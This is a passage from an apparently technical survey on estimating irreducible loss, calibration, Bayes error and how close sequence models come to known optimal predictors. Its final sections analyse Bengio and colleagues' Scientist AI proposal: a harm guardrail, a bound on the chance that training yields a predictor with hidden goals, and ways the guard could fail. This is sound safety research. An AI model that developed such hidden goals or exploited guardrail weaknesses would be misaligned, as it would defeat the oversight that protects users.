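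The method also works on short texts. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters on true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with two randomly chosen statements for each question. They divided the model's probability for a statement by its probability for the same statement when that statement had already been given once as an answer. For a calibrated model, one minus this ratio is an upper bound on the chance that the statement is false. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.094 for a statement spelling out "seven". The share of false statements was usually slightly below the bound. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more.

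Calibration on pairs is therefore a real assumption, and it is hard to check for long answers. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the product $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ on held-out pairs to correct the model's variance estimate. The resulting intervals for the true probabilities are valid, on average over cases, for any source and any model, but they can be wide. With a corrected variance of 0.0004, the 95% interval extends 0.09 on either side of the prediction.

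### Several labels per input

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to any number of labels. In its example, a model looks at many X-rays and predicts a 50% chance that each patient needs a cast. With two doctors' independent opinions on each X-ray, we can tell whether every X-ray is ambiguous or each is clear one way or the other.

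The method starts with an ordinary classifier and groups images that receive similar predictions. For each group, it collects $k$ labels per image and records each image's label shares. The model then predicts the whole collection of shares instead of a single average. If the collection matches the true mixture of probabilities in the group, the model is higher-order calibrated, and the average entropy of the collection equals the average irreducible uncertainty of the group. Two labels per image are enough for the Brier score. For log loss with two classes, the number of labels the proof requires grows as the allowed error to the power −1.39, so halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many.

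The tests used CIFAR-10H and FER+, which has 36,000 faces with ten emotion labels each. The table shows the average error in the estimated entropy.

| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not reported |

An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as two labels per image.

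The larger CIFAR-10H errors are puzzling because an estimate of zero for every image should have an average error of only 0.17 nats, the average label entropy that Ahdritz and colleagues give. Their average error may give more weight to groups of ambiguous images. The small errors in the last rows also need careful interpretation, because the "true" entropy is the plug-in entropy of 10 or 50 labels. If four emotions are equally likely, the plug-in entropy of ten labels is about 0.15 nats too low on average.

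Even so, these data allow a rough split of log loss into irreducible and excess loss. On half of CIFAR-10H, the predictions of Johnson and colleagues' best networks had an average KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the label shares. Adding the label shares' entropy of 0.17 nats gives a log loss of about 0.32 nats, nearly half of it excess. Those networks classified about 95% of the images correctly.

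The amount of data needed for Ahdritz and colleagues' guarantee can grow as the number of possible answers to the power $k$. For $k = 2$, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues also point out that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once.

### The lowest possible classification error

Repeated labels can also show how close a classifier is to the lowest possible error rate, known as the Bayes error. If "yes" has probability $p$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, and the Bayes error is the average of this over cases. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate it without using the images, by replacing $p$ with the share of people who said "yes".

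The estimate is too low on average. If $p$ is 0.5 and three people answer, the minority share is zero a quarter of the time and one third otherwise, for an average of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the bias with $m$ labels is at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{|2p-1|\,m}$$

in each case, with a separate limit for probabilities near one half. At $p=0.9$ and 50 labels, this is 0.002.

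For CIFAR-10H, with its images sorted into animals and other things, the bound on the bias is 0.00276, compared with 0.557 under the earlier bound. But this figure depends on the assumption that the Bayes error is no higher than 0.05%, the error of a Vision Transformer (a large image classifier) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H disagreed more than that. If the Bayes error for their labels were 0.5%, the same formula would allow a bias of up to about 0.0095.

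Ishida and colleagues collected repeated labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, which they divided into two classes. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%. A standard network had an error of 3.85% when scored against randomly chosen human labels, so it was within about 0.4 percentage points of the best possible classifier. Its excess log loss may still have been substantial, as the calibration examples showed.

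They also estimated the Bayes error for accepting or rejecting papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and got between 6.8% and 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023. Each paper had only one decision, so they converted reviewers' average scores into calibrated probabilities. This estimates the lowest error possible for someone who sees only the score. Someone who reads the paper might do better. Ushio and colleagues show how large the difference can be with an example of two equally common, perfectly separable classes, where a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated but gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% instead of zero. Ushio and colleagues also prove that an estimate corrected by isotonic calibration converges to the true Bayes error if the original scores rank all cases in the order of their true probabilities, but one outcome per case isn't enough to check that ranking fully.

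### Are people independent draws from the source?

On CIFAR-10, Ishida and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer's error was below the estimated Bayes error for each of four ways of sorting the classes into two groups, which should be impossible. Duplicates of training images in the test set did not explain this, because the error stayed below the estimate on a fresh test set.

The likely explanation is that the two sets of labels came from different processes. The CIFAR-10 pictures were found by searching the web for a class name. They were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people removed mistakes. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes. Their disagreement measures how hard a blurry picture is for a person to recognise. The low resolution was considered useful for CIFAR-10H because it made people's answers vary. When Ishida and colleagues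 scored the Vision Transformer against the CIFAR-10H labels, its error was equal to or slightly above the estimated Bayes error.

The same problem affects all of these methods. If people's answers have probabilities $r$ and the real outcome has probabilities $p$, pairs of human answers measure the entropy of $r$ and a model's distance from $r$. The resulting floor can be too high, as it was here, or too low. It can be too low because, for example, two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will agree on a diagnosis even when the patient's outcome is uncertain. Careless answers are another source of error. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) reports that 2,571 people each labelled 200 images for CIFAR-10H, so one careless person affects many images and the errors across images are not independent.

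Comparing the original outcome with the repeated answers partly checks whether they come from the same distribution. If they do, the original should match a human answer as often as two human answers match each other. Suppose 80% of people call a blurry picture a cat, 20% call it a dog, and the original label is always "cat". Two people agree 68% of the time, but a person agrees with the original label 80% of the time. Unequal rates like these show that the distributions differ, though equal rates would not prove that they are the same.

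For text, the nearest equivalent is the cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who gave that word (*surprisal is Not a Theory*, 2026). *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses a large collection of 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 answers each.

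A hundred answers contain 4,950 pairs, enough for a useful estimate of the agreement rate. Suppose 60 people give one word, 20 give another and the last 20 each give a word nobody else gives. The agreement rate is 0.396, so the estimated lower bound on the entropy is 0.93 nats. The plug-in estimate is 1.55 nats, which is probably too low because 100 answers can miss rare words. A word with a probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of not appearing.

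*Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) found that GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia, all now old, greatly underestimated the probabilities of people's answers. The paper suggests that web text may be a poor guide to these answers, and that splitting words into several tokens may distort the comparison. The gap can't count as excess loss on web text, because a model that matched the writers of that text perfectly could still fail to match volunteers completing a psychologist's sentence.

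Nair and Oh (2026) report in *Clozing the Gap* that language models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than cloze probabilities do, so cloze data are not clearly the better standard even for human reading. They find evidence that the models do better partly because cloze data have low resolution and because models assign more accurate probabilities to uncommon words.

The objection doesn't apply when the source is a program that anyone can run again. Ahdritz and colleagues mention training a small model to imitate a large one, where the developer can sample the large model's answers to the same question as many times as they like. The small model's irreducible loss is then the entropy of those answers, which may be far from the entropy of the text the large model was trained on.

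## How close do sequence models come when the optimum is known?

Researchers who write the program that generates their data can sometimes calculate the true probability of each next symbol, and therefore the irreducible loss. Subtracting this from a model's loss gives the model's excess loss, apart from sampling error. The calculation isn't feasible for a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed, but it is for many simpler sources.

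### Calculating the optimum

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. If $\mu(a)$ is the long-run share of symbols that are $a$, and $T_a$ is the distribution of the symbol after $a$, the entropy rate is

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\, H(T_a).$$

Suppose that after an A the next letter is A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, and that after a B the two letters are equally likely. Five sixths of the letters are then As, so the entropy rate is $\tfrac56 \times 0.325 + \tfrac16 \times 0.693 = 0.386$ nats.

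A random walk on a network of points is also a Markov chain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict such walks follow scaling laws even when the data contain no power-law structure. One could fit a constant plus a power law to these losses and compare the constant with the true entropy rate. This check is impossible for ordinary text, whose true entropy rate is unknown.

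In a hidden Markov model, the states are hidden, and each state emits a visible symbol at random. Suppose someone flips one of two coins, a fair coin and a biased coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, and swaps coins after each flip with probability 0.1. The best predictor, called the forward algorithm, uses the past flips to update the probability that each coin is in use. If both coins are equally likely, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.7. After a 0, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the biased coin to 0.167, and the possible swap raises it to 0.233, so the predicted probability of a 1 on the next flip is 0.593. After a 1, it would be 0.746 instead. The entropy rate usually has no simple formula, but the forward algorithm's average loss on a simulated sequence converges to it as the sequence gets longer.

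A context-free grammar builds a sentence by repeatedly replacing one symbol with several others, which forms a tree. Different trees can produce the same sentence, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trees that produce it. The inside–outside algorithm computes this sum without listing every tree. Its inside pass finds the probability that each grammar symbol generates each stretch of the sentence, working from short stretches to long ones. Its outside pass works back from the whole sentence to a missing word and gives the exact probability of every candidate for that word.

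Even when the grammar is known, a published entropy may not be the lowest achievable loss. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimates entropies for random grammars from blocks of two adjacent symbols. This gives the uncertainty about a symbol given only one neighbour, which can be higher than the entropy rate if more distant symbols also help predict it.

Text sampled from a language model also has a known optimum, because the model's own probabilities are the true ones. A second model's excess loss on this text is the average KL divergence from the first model to the second. The probabilities must be the ones used for sampling. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens, and the optimum is then the distribution over the tokens that remain.

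### The cost of learning a coin's bias

In most experiments, the researchers draw new source parameters for each sequence and hide them from the model. The best predictor is then the posterior predictive, and its loss is above the source's entropy because it has to infer the parameters from the symbols seen so far. For a coin, we can calculate this excess loss exactly.

Take the earlier coin again, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros in $n$ flips, the learner gives "one" a probability of $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. Multiplying its predictions along a whole sequence gives

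$$\frac{n_1!\, n_0!}{(n+1)!},$$

whatever the order of the flips. There are $n!/(n_1!\,n_0!)$ possible orders, so each number of ones from 0 to $n$ has a total probability of $1/(n+1)$. In other words, the learner starts by treating all $n+1$ counts as equally likely.

Someone who knows the bias $\theta$ also treats all orders of a given count as equally likely, but knows that counts near $\theta n$ are more common. The learner's expected excess loss is therefore $\ln(n+1)$ minus the entropy of the count. The count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n\theta(1-\theta)}$ and is roughly Gaussian, so its entropy is about $\tfrac12 \ln\big(2\pi e\, n\theta(1-\theta)\big)$. This gives

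$$\text{total excess} \approx \ln(n+1) - \tfrac12 \ln\big(2\pi e\, n\theta(1-\theta)\big) \approx \tfrac12 \ln n + \text{constant}.$$

For a coin with bias 0.7, the constant is −0.64.

| Flips | Total excess (nats) | Excess per flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 2.82 | 0.0028 |
| 10,000 | 3.97 | 0.0004 |

Comparing a model's loss with the entropy alone can make an optimal model look suboptimal, or hide poor learning. On sequences of 100 flips, the optimal learner has a loss of 0.628 nats per flip, which is 0.017 above the entropy of 0.611, so a model with that loss has no room to improve. On sequences of 1,000 flips, the optimal learner's excess over the entropy is 0.0028 nats per flip. If a model's excess is 0.006, more than half of it comes from poor learning, even though the whole excess is only 1% of the entropy.

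The learner is optimal only on average over the prior, so a fair test draws many biases from the prior and averages the results.

A more informative prior lowers the excess loss. If the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the learner gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin does, so its total excess loss is at most $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit, however long the sequence.

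Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers benefit from such a prior as much as an optimal learner would. They trained one small two-layer model on coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. By the formula above, an optimal learner's excess loss over 257 flips should be about 3.28 bits with the uniform prior and one bit with the two-point prior, a difference of 2.28. The two transformers' losses differed by 2.293 bits, with a standard error of 0.015. On sequences from its own training prior, each model's total loss over 256 predictions exceeded the optimal learner's by at most 0.002 bits.

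### Structure that a model has to discover

Feder and Urbanke also built harder sources, in which observations in one context help prediction in another. One such source has 16 labels, each standing for a pair of, say, one of two letters and one of eight digits. The letters and the digits follow separate Markov chains. Each sequence has new chains and a new random assignment of labels to pairs, and the predictor sees only the labels. A learner has to estimate 240 free probabilities if it ignores the pairs, but only 58 if it discovers them.

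The optimal learner isn't given the assignment either. It averages over all 259,459,200 assignments that make a difference, giving more weight to those that fit the sequence so far. Identifying one of that many equally likely assignments takes 27.95 bits. Over 1,024 predictions, the optimal learner's total loss was 27.5 bits higher than that of a learner given the assignment, which is nearly the full 27.95 bits.

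The next table shows losses in bits. Where there are two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Predictor | Excess over entropy after 1,024 tokens | Gap to the optimal learner | Total gap over 1,024 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal learner | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal learner that ignores the pairs | 0.124 | 0.086 | not reported |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.143 and 0.134 | 0.105 and 0.096 | 108 and 105 |
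| Transformer, eight layers | 0.040 and 0.040 | 0.0024 and 0.0018 | 9.6 and 8.5 |

The two-layer models did slightly worse than a learner that ignores the pairs. Without a known optimum, nobody could have told from their losses that the models had missed the structure. The optimal learner's loss also exceeds the entropy, by about 95% as much as the eight-layer models' loss does.

The eight-layer models had 48 times as many parameters as the two-layer models and trained on four times as many sequences. Training the two-layer models on the larger number of sequences lowered their final loss by only about 0.014 bits, so size accounts for most of the improvement. Two four-layer models that differed only in random seed finished 0.107 and 0.056 bits above the entropy, so one training run is weak evidence of what an architecture can achieve.

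A model's gap to the optimum can be much larger early in a long sequence than at the end. When the pairs were the same in every sequence, with eight possible values for each half, the two-layer model's largest gap to the optimal learner was 0.124 bits, after 32 tokens. After 1,024 tokens, the gap was below 0.01 bits. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the middle of a sequence is hardest. Early predictions stay close to the prior and late ones stay close to the observed frequencies, but predictions in between have to combine both.

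They also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They took the transformer trained on the fixed pairs and shuffled the labels in the test sequences. The optimal learner for the training data still assumes that the two halves of each pair follow separate chains, which is no longer true. Its excess can't fall below

$$H(U' \mid U) + H(V' \mid V) - H(U', V' \mid U, V),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the two halves of the current token, as read with the old pairs, and $U'$ and $V'$ are those of the next. In one setting, this limit was 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the optimal learner's excess was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. The transformer had learned the right prediction for its training distribution almost perfectly, and for that reason it had a large excess on another source that no amount of context would remove.

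### Plateaus that are not the floor

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from a small random grammar. Each level of the grammar has eight possible symbols, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below. After three rounds of expansion, a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens, and its tree has one of 1,872 possible shapes. In the test sentences, every symbol expanded into three, which happens in only one in 8,192 training sentences.

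The loss fell in steps, and Parley could explain each one. A uniform guess has a loss of 2.08 nats. The first plateau was near 1.21 nats, the calculated loss of a predictor that uses the last two known tokens but can't tell whether the final rule produced two tokens or three. The second was near 0.69 nats, the loss once the model can tell which of the two happened. The loss then fell twice more, as the model began to use two levels of rules and then all three. The final loss matched the optimum from the inside–outside algorithm.

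Parley uses four checkpoints to represent these stages, taken after 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 training steps. The loss stayed near 0.69 nats for thousands of steps, and someone watching it could easily have mistaken that value for the irreducible loss. As in the cellular automaton experiments, a flat curve hid excess loss. Here the excess did come down with more training, but the checkpoint at the optimum had trained for 128 times as many steps as the one at 0.69 nats.

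The number of layers also mattered. When every sentence had the same tree shape, three layers were enough to reach the optimum. When the shapes varied, three-layer models did not reach it, even with much wider layers, a search over training settings, and about ten million training steps. Six-layer and twelve-layer models did reach it, with almost identical training curves. Parley conjectures, without proof, that four layers are the minimum for varying shapes. A developer who had scaled up only the width of three-layer models would have mistaken their remaining excess error for irreducible loss.

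### Hidden states and sudden changes

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested how well a transformer updates beliefs on sequences from hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model and began with a description of that model's probabilities, so the transformer had to update beliefs but didn't have to learn the source. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats between the transformer's predictions and the exact ones.

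The paper also reports a total variation distance of 0.018, but this figure and the reported KL divergence can't both be right. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of 0.018 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported value. Even 0.00065 nats would be a small error. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the models predicted the next symbol or the hidden state, so the divergence may not measure excess loss on the next symbol.

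Their test of associative recall separates architectures more clearly. The model reads 16 pairs of symbols, then is shown one symbol and has to give its partner. The text determines the answer, so the irreducible loss is zero. A transformer was right every time. Mamba, which keeps a compressed running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it, was right 97.8% of the time. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was right 0.5% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

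LSTMs do well when a few running totals are enough to compute the optimal prediction. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small LSTMs on ten prediction tasks with an exact posterior predictive, including coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice and Gaussian measurements. Over sequences of 20 observations, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. Networks without a running memory, which saw only the last few observations, did much worse.

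In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used coins whose bias changes without warning. In one of their sources, the bias changes halfway through the sequence with probability one half. If it does, the same rule applies to each half, and so on. For 256 flips, this allows about $2 \times 10^{45}$ patterns of changes, but an efficient algorithm averages over all of them exactly.

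Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network, ten times each. The best run of every kind came close to the optimal learner on the source it had trained on, although the simplest recurrent network was slightly worse on this source. Some kinds did so less reliably than others. When tested on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, every kind fell further behind the optimal learner, so matching it at the training length did not mean that a network had learned a method that works at any length.

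*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Grau-Moya and colleagues, trains networks on the output of random computer programs to approximate Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all programs and favours short ones. No algorithm can compute that average exactly, so there is no exact loss to compare with. For sources with a variable but limited memory, context-tree weighting does give the exact optimum, and Feder and Urbanke report that Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks reached its loss.

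How close a predictor appears to the optimum depends partly on how the gap is measured. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator at estimating hidden quantities from noisy observations. The difference between them was very small relative to the exact estimator's own excess error. But the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which that error was large, which makes any given difference look smaller. Reporting the gap in nats or bits per symbol avoids this problem.

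### Looking inside the network

If a network reaches the optimal loss, its activations should contain whatever the optimal predictor must store. Parley tested this by training linear probes to predict three of the tree's hidden symbols from the activations. Each drop in the loss coincided with another of these symbols becoming predictable. In the trained six-layer and twelve-layer models, the probes could first predict the symbol nearest the root around the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last token. This order resembles the inside pass followed by the outside pass.

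Mikulik and colleagues tried to translate between the internal states of their LSTMs and those of the optimal predictor, which for coins are the counts of heads and tails. Translating from network to optimal predictor worked well, and the translated states gave nearly the same predictions. The reverse sometimes failed, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may represent them differently.

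Mikulik and colleagues found that they could often match the states of untrained networks to the optimal states about as well as those of trained ones. A random recurrent network tends to send each history to a different state, and a flexible enough translator can extract the counts from those states. Reading a belief from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Feder and Urbanke likewise caution that matching the optimal learner's loss does not establish that a transformer computes a posterior.

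### What carries over to natural data?

Failures on synthetic sources are more informative than successes. If a network can't look up one of 16 pairs, it will probably also fail to use similar relationships in text, and some of its loss on text will be excess. Success doesn't rule out excess loss on text, because text may contain structure that none of these sources has.

Even on synthetic data, networks don't always match the expected Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke cite experiments by Raventós and colleagues (2023) on linear regression, in which the number of different tasks in the training data changed what networks learned. In some cases a network predicted as if only its training tasks were possible, and in others as if tasks came from a continuous range. Each behavior is optimal under a different prior, and a network can be close to one optimum and far from the other, so calling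 a network near-optimal requires specifying the prior.

One test of Bayesian prediction doesn't require a known source. When the order of observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's current probability for an outcome must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next observation, weighted by how likely it currently rates each observation. After four ones in ten flips, the learner in the coin example gives "one" a probability of 5/12. The next flip will change this to 6/13 or 5/13, and the weighted average of those is 5/12. According to Feder and Urbanke, Falck and colleagues (2024) found that language models violate this condition. Passing the test would not show that a predictor is close to optimal, since a predictor that always gives "one" a probability of 0.7 also passes.

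The synthetic sources also have much shorter memories than text. Feder and Urbanke's sequences have about a thousand tokens and Parley's at most 27. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found that language models' uncertainty about the next tokens of a book kept falling as the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, by a total of 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token. None of these synthetic tests shows whether a model makes the best use of a context that long.

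Human text also contains rarer structure than Parley's grammar. In the grammar, each three-way rule at the top of the tree occurs once in 256 training sentences, so each appeared about a million times over two million training steps. Human text has a long tail of names, facts and constructions that may appear only once or twice in a model's training data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a related error, the difference between the entropy of the text a model generates and the model's loss on human text. In a simplified theory, this error shrinks very slowly with more training data if the data follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, as English words roughly do. Among real models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones accumulated the error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

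The same error limits what we can learn from text sampled from a language model. Such text has a realistic vocabulary and a known optimum, but earlier work found that its entropy per token rises as the text gets longer. Its irreducible loss can therefore differ from that of human text. A second model's excess loss on it measures only how well that model imitates the first.

Random grammars could provide more realistic sources. De Giuli uses them to derive two regularities of real text: Zipf's law, which relates a word's frequency to its rank, and Heaps' law, which relates vocabulary size to text length. But the exact calculation becomes slow for long texts, because the number of operations in the inside pass grows with the cube of the length. For a grammar with 64,000 rules, the largest size in an earlier simulation study that De Giuli discusses, a text of 1,000 tokens takes roughly $10^{13}$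 multiplications, and a text of 100,000 tokens takes a million times as many. The trees in those simulations had only about 15 leaves on average.

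## What does the uncertainty leave of claims that a predictor is near-optimal?

For a coin or a small grammar, researchers can calculate the lowest achievable loss and subtract it from a model's loss. For language models on real text, they have only a fitted range for that minimum, so any claim that a model is near-optimal carries the same uncertainty.

### The best models on recent text

Of the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested on their August 2026 web text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, 0.334 nats per byte. They extrapolated from the losses of smaller models to estimate that the floor is between 0.260 and 0.334. DeepSeek's excess loss is therefore between zero and 0.074 nats per byte, or up to 22% of its loss. At the central estimate of the floor, 0.317, the excess is 0.016, or 5%.

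| Model | Loss | Excess if floor is 0.334 | Excess if floor is 0.317 | Excess if floor is 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.135 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is 0.061 lower than Qwen2.5-72B's. The loss could still fall by more than that if the floor is 0.260, but only by about a quarter as much if the floor is 0.317. All five models have downloadable weights, and a stronger closed model could lower the top of the range.

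The range includes zero excess because it was capped, not because there is evidence that DeepSeek is perfect. About a fifth of the uncapped range lay above a loss that a model had already achieved. No model's loss can show that an estimated floor is too low, so the excess could be greater than 0.074.

A model whose loss is within 5% of the floor could still be easy to tell apart from the source, because a small excess per byte adds up over a document. Pythia's tokens average 4.7 bytes on this text. If the floor is 0.260 nats per byte, its excess of 0.074 nats per byte is 0.35 nats per token, or about 345 nats for a document of 1,000 tokens. At the central floor of 0.317, the excess is 0.077 nats per token, or 77 nats per document. Suppose someone who knew the true probabilities had to tell human text from the model's output, starting from even odds. On human text, they would reach odds of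 100 to 1 after about 13 tokens at the lower floor and about 60 at the central one.

The range also leaves out the errors described earlier from the small sample of text, the assumed formula and treating the disagreement curves as exact. In the earlier worked example, the standard error from sampling was 0.009 nats per byte, which is more than half of the central excess, although some of it would cancel between the loss and the floor. If DeepSeek had memorised some of the passages, both its loss and the cap would be too low. Its excess would be larger if measured against the entropy given a longer context.

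### A safety argument based on closeness to an ideal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. The paper argued that the system's training objective has a single optimal solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution and make it safer. Bengio and colleagues developed this into a formal argument in 2026.

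The central component is a predictor $Q$, which estimates the probability that one statement is true given others. Most training text becomes a record that somebody made a claim. Whether the claim is true stays unknown, and the predictor estimates how likely it is. The predictor's target is the posterior predictive $P_n$, which is determined by a stated prior and a fixed dataset.

Before each answer is released, a guardrail uses $Q$ to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor it is guarding, it could fail if the predictor keeps underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of harm, calculated under $P_n$, by more than a chosen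 limit.

They require a training objective $J$ that works like a divergence from the posterior:

$$J(Q) \ge 0, \qquad J(Q) = 0 \text{ only if } Q = P_n \text{ on every query.}$$

They then sort all possible predictors into bands of equal width according to $J$. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they make their errors in different places. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The share in each band is then at most $C \times R$ throughout training. Averaging over bands gives

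$$\Pr(\text{training has produced a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They expect $C$ to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing in training directly favors dangerous predictors.

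The tiny number in the chatbot example depends on errors being independent across turns, which the theorem does not assume. A predictor that misunderstands one kind of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and the share might then be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix, noting that dangerous predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors coincide with changes that hardly affect the objective.

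### Which steps need a known excess?

Uncertainty about the irreducible loss doesn't weaken this part of the argument, because the bound contains neither that loss nor the predictor's distance from the posterior. The bound applies early in training as well as late. If the objective included an unknown constant, such as the entropy of the data, it would shift every predictor's score equally, so predictors with the same excess would still have the same score.

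$R$ and $C$ are hard to estimate, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute them directly. They propose sampling predictors from narrow bands and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that $R$ is small. Finding none proves little, because even if 1,000 random predictors from a band include no dangerous one, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of the predictors in that band are dangerous. A fair sample from the relevant bands would also be hard to get, because random initialization almost never produces a predictor as good as a trained one.

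The argument that the predictor $Q$ is accurate depends on its distance from the posterior $P_n$. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, both a threshold $\delta_t$ and the share of deployment queries on which $Q$ differs from $P_n$ by more than $\delta_t$ fall to zero. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, the predictor will seldom give a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%.

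A developer who deploys the system after a finite amount of training needs a numerical bound on the error. Suppose the posterior probability of harm must be below 1%, and $Q$ is known to be within 0.4 percentage points of that probability. The developer can then safely release answers for which $Q$ is below 0.6%. If the error could be a full percentage point, no value of $Q$ is low enough to meet the requirement. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying this error to future work.

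Average loss is a poor way to get that number, even when the minimum loss is known. If the posterior is 1% and the predictor estimates 0.6%, the excess loss on that query is only 0.0011 nats. If the posterior is 10% and the predictor estimates 0.1%, the excess is 0.37 nats, but when such queries are one in 10,000, they add less than 0.00004 nats to the average. The minimum loss for web text is uncertain by 0.074 nats per byte, so log loss on text can't reveal errors this rare.

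Bengio and colleagues require the objective to give safety-relevant queries at least a minimum weight, to make such errors more visible. If that weight is 1% and no query's loss can be negative, the average loss on safety-relevant queries is at most 100 times $J$. Turning this bound into a useful guarantee still requires knowing $J$.

They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C$ is small. If the predictor converges to the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. This requires the posterior to be safe over a whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to check or assume that it is. The result also holds only in the limit, so it can't be applied to a particular trained predictor unless someone can measure how far that predictor is from the posterior.

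Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers only hidden goals that arise in the predictor itself, not misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures harm under $P_n$, so a predictor with $J = 0$ could miss a hazard that the dataset contains too little information to reveal. They conjecture that $R$ is small in realistic cases, which a structural argument supports but which has not yet been established for any specific scenario.

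### Objectives whose minimum is known

Log loss on data has an unknown minimum, while the divergence from a posterior has a minimum of zero. A developer who could calculate the divergence could train on it and see how close it gets to zero, but the calculation normally requires the posterior.

Let the weight $w(h)$ of a hypothesis $h$ be its prior probability times the probability of the data given $h$. The posterior probability of $h$ is $w(h)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the weights of all hypotheses. A program may be able to calculate any single weight easily, but there may be far too many weights to add up.

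A consistency condition avoids the sum. If an approximation $q$ matches the posterior exactly, $\ln w(h) - \ln q(h)$ equals $\ln Z$ for every hypothesis. A developer can therefore fit a constant $c$ and calculate the residual

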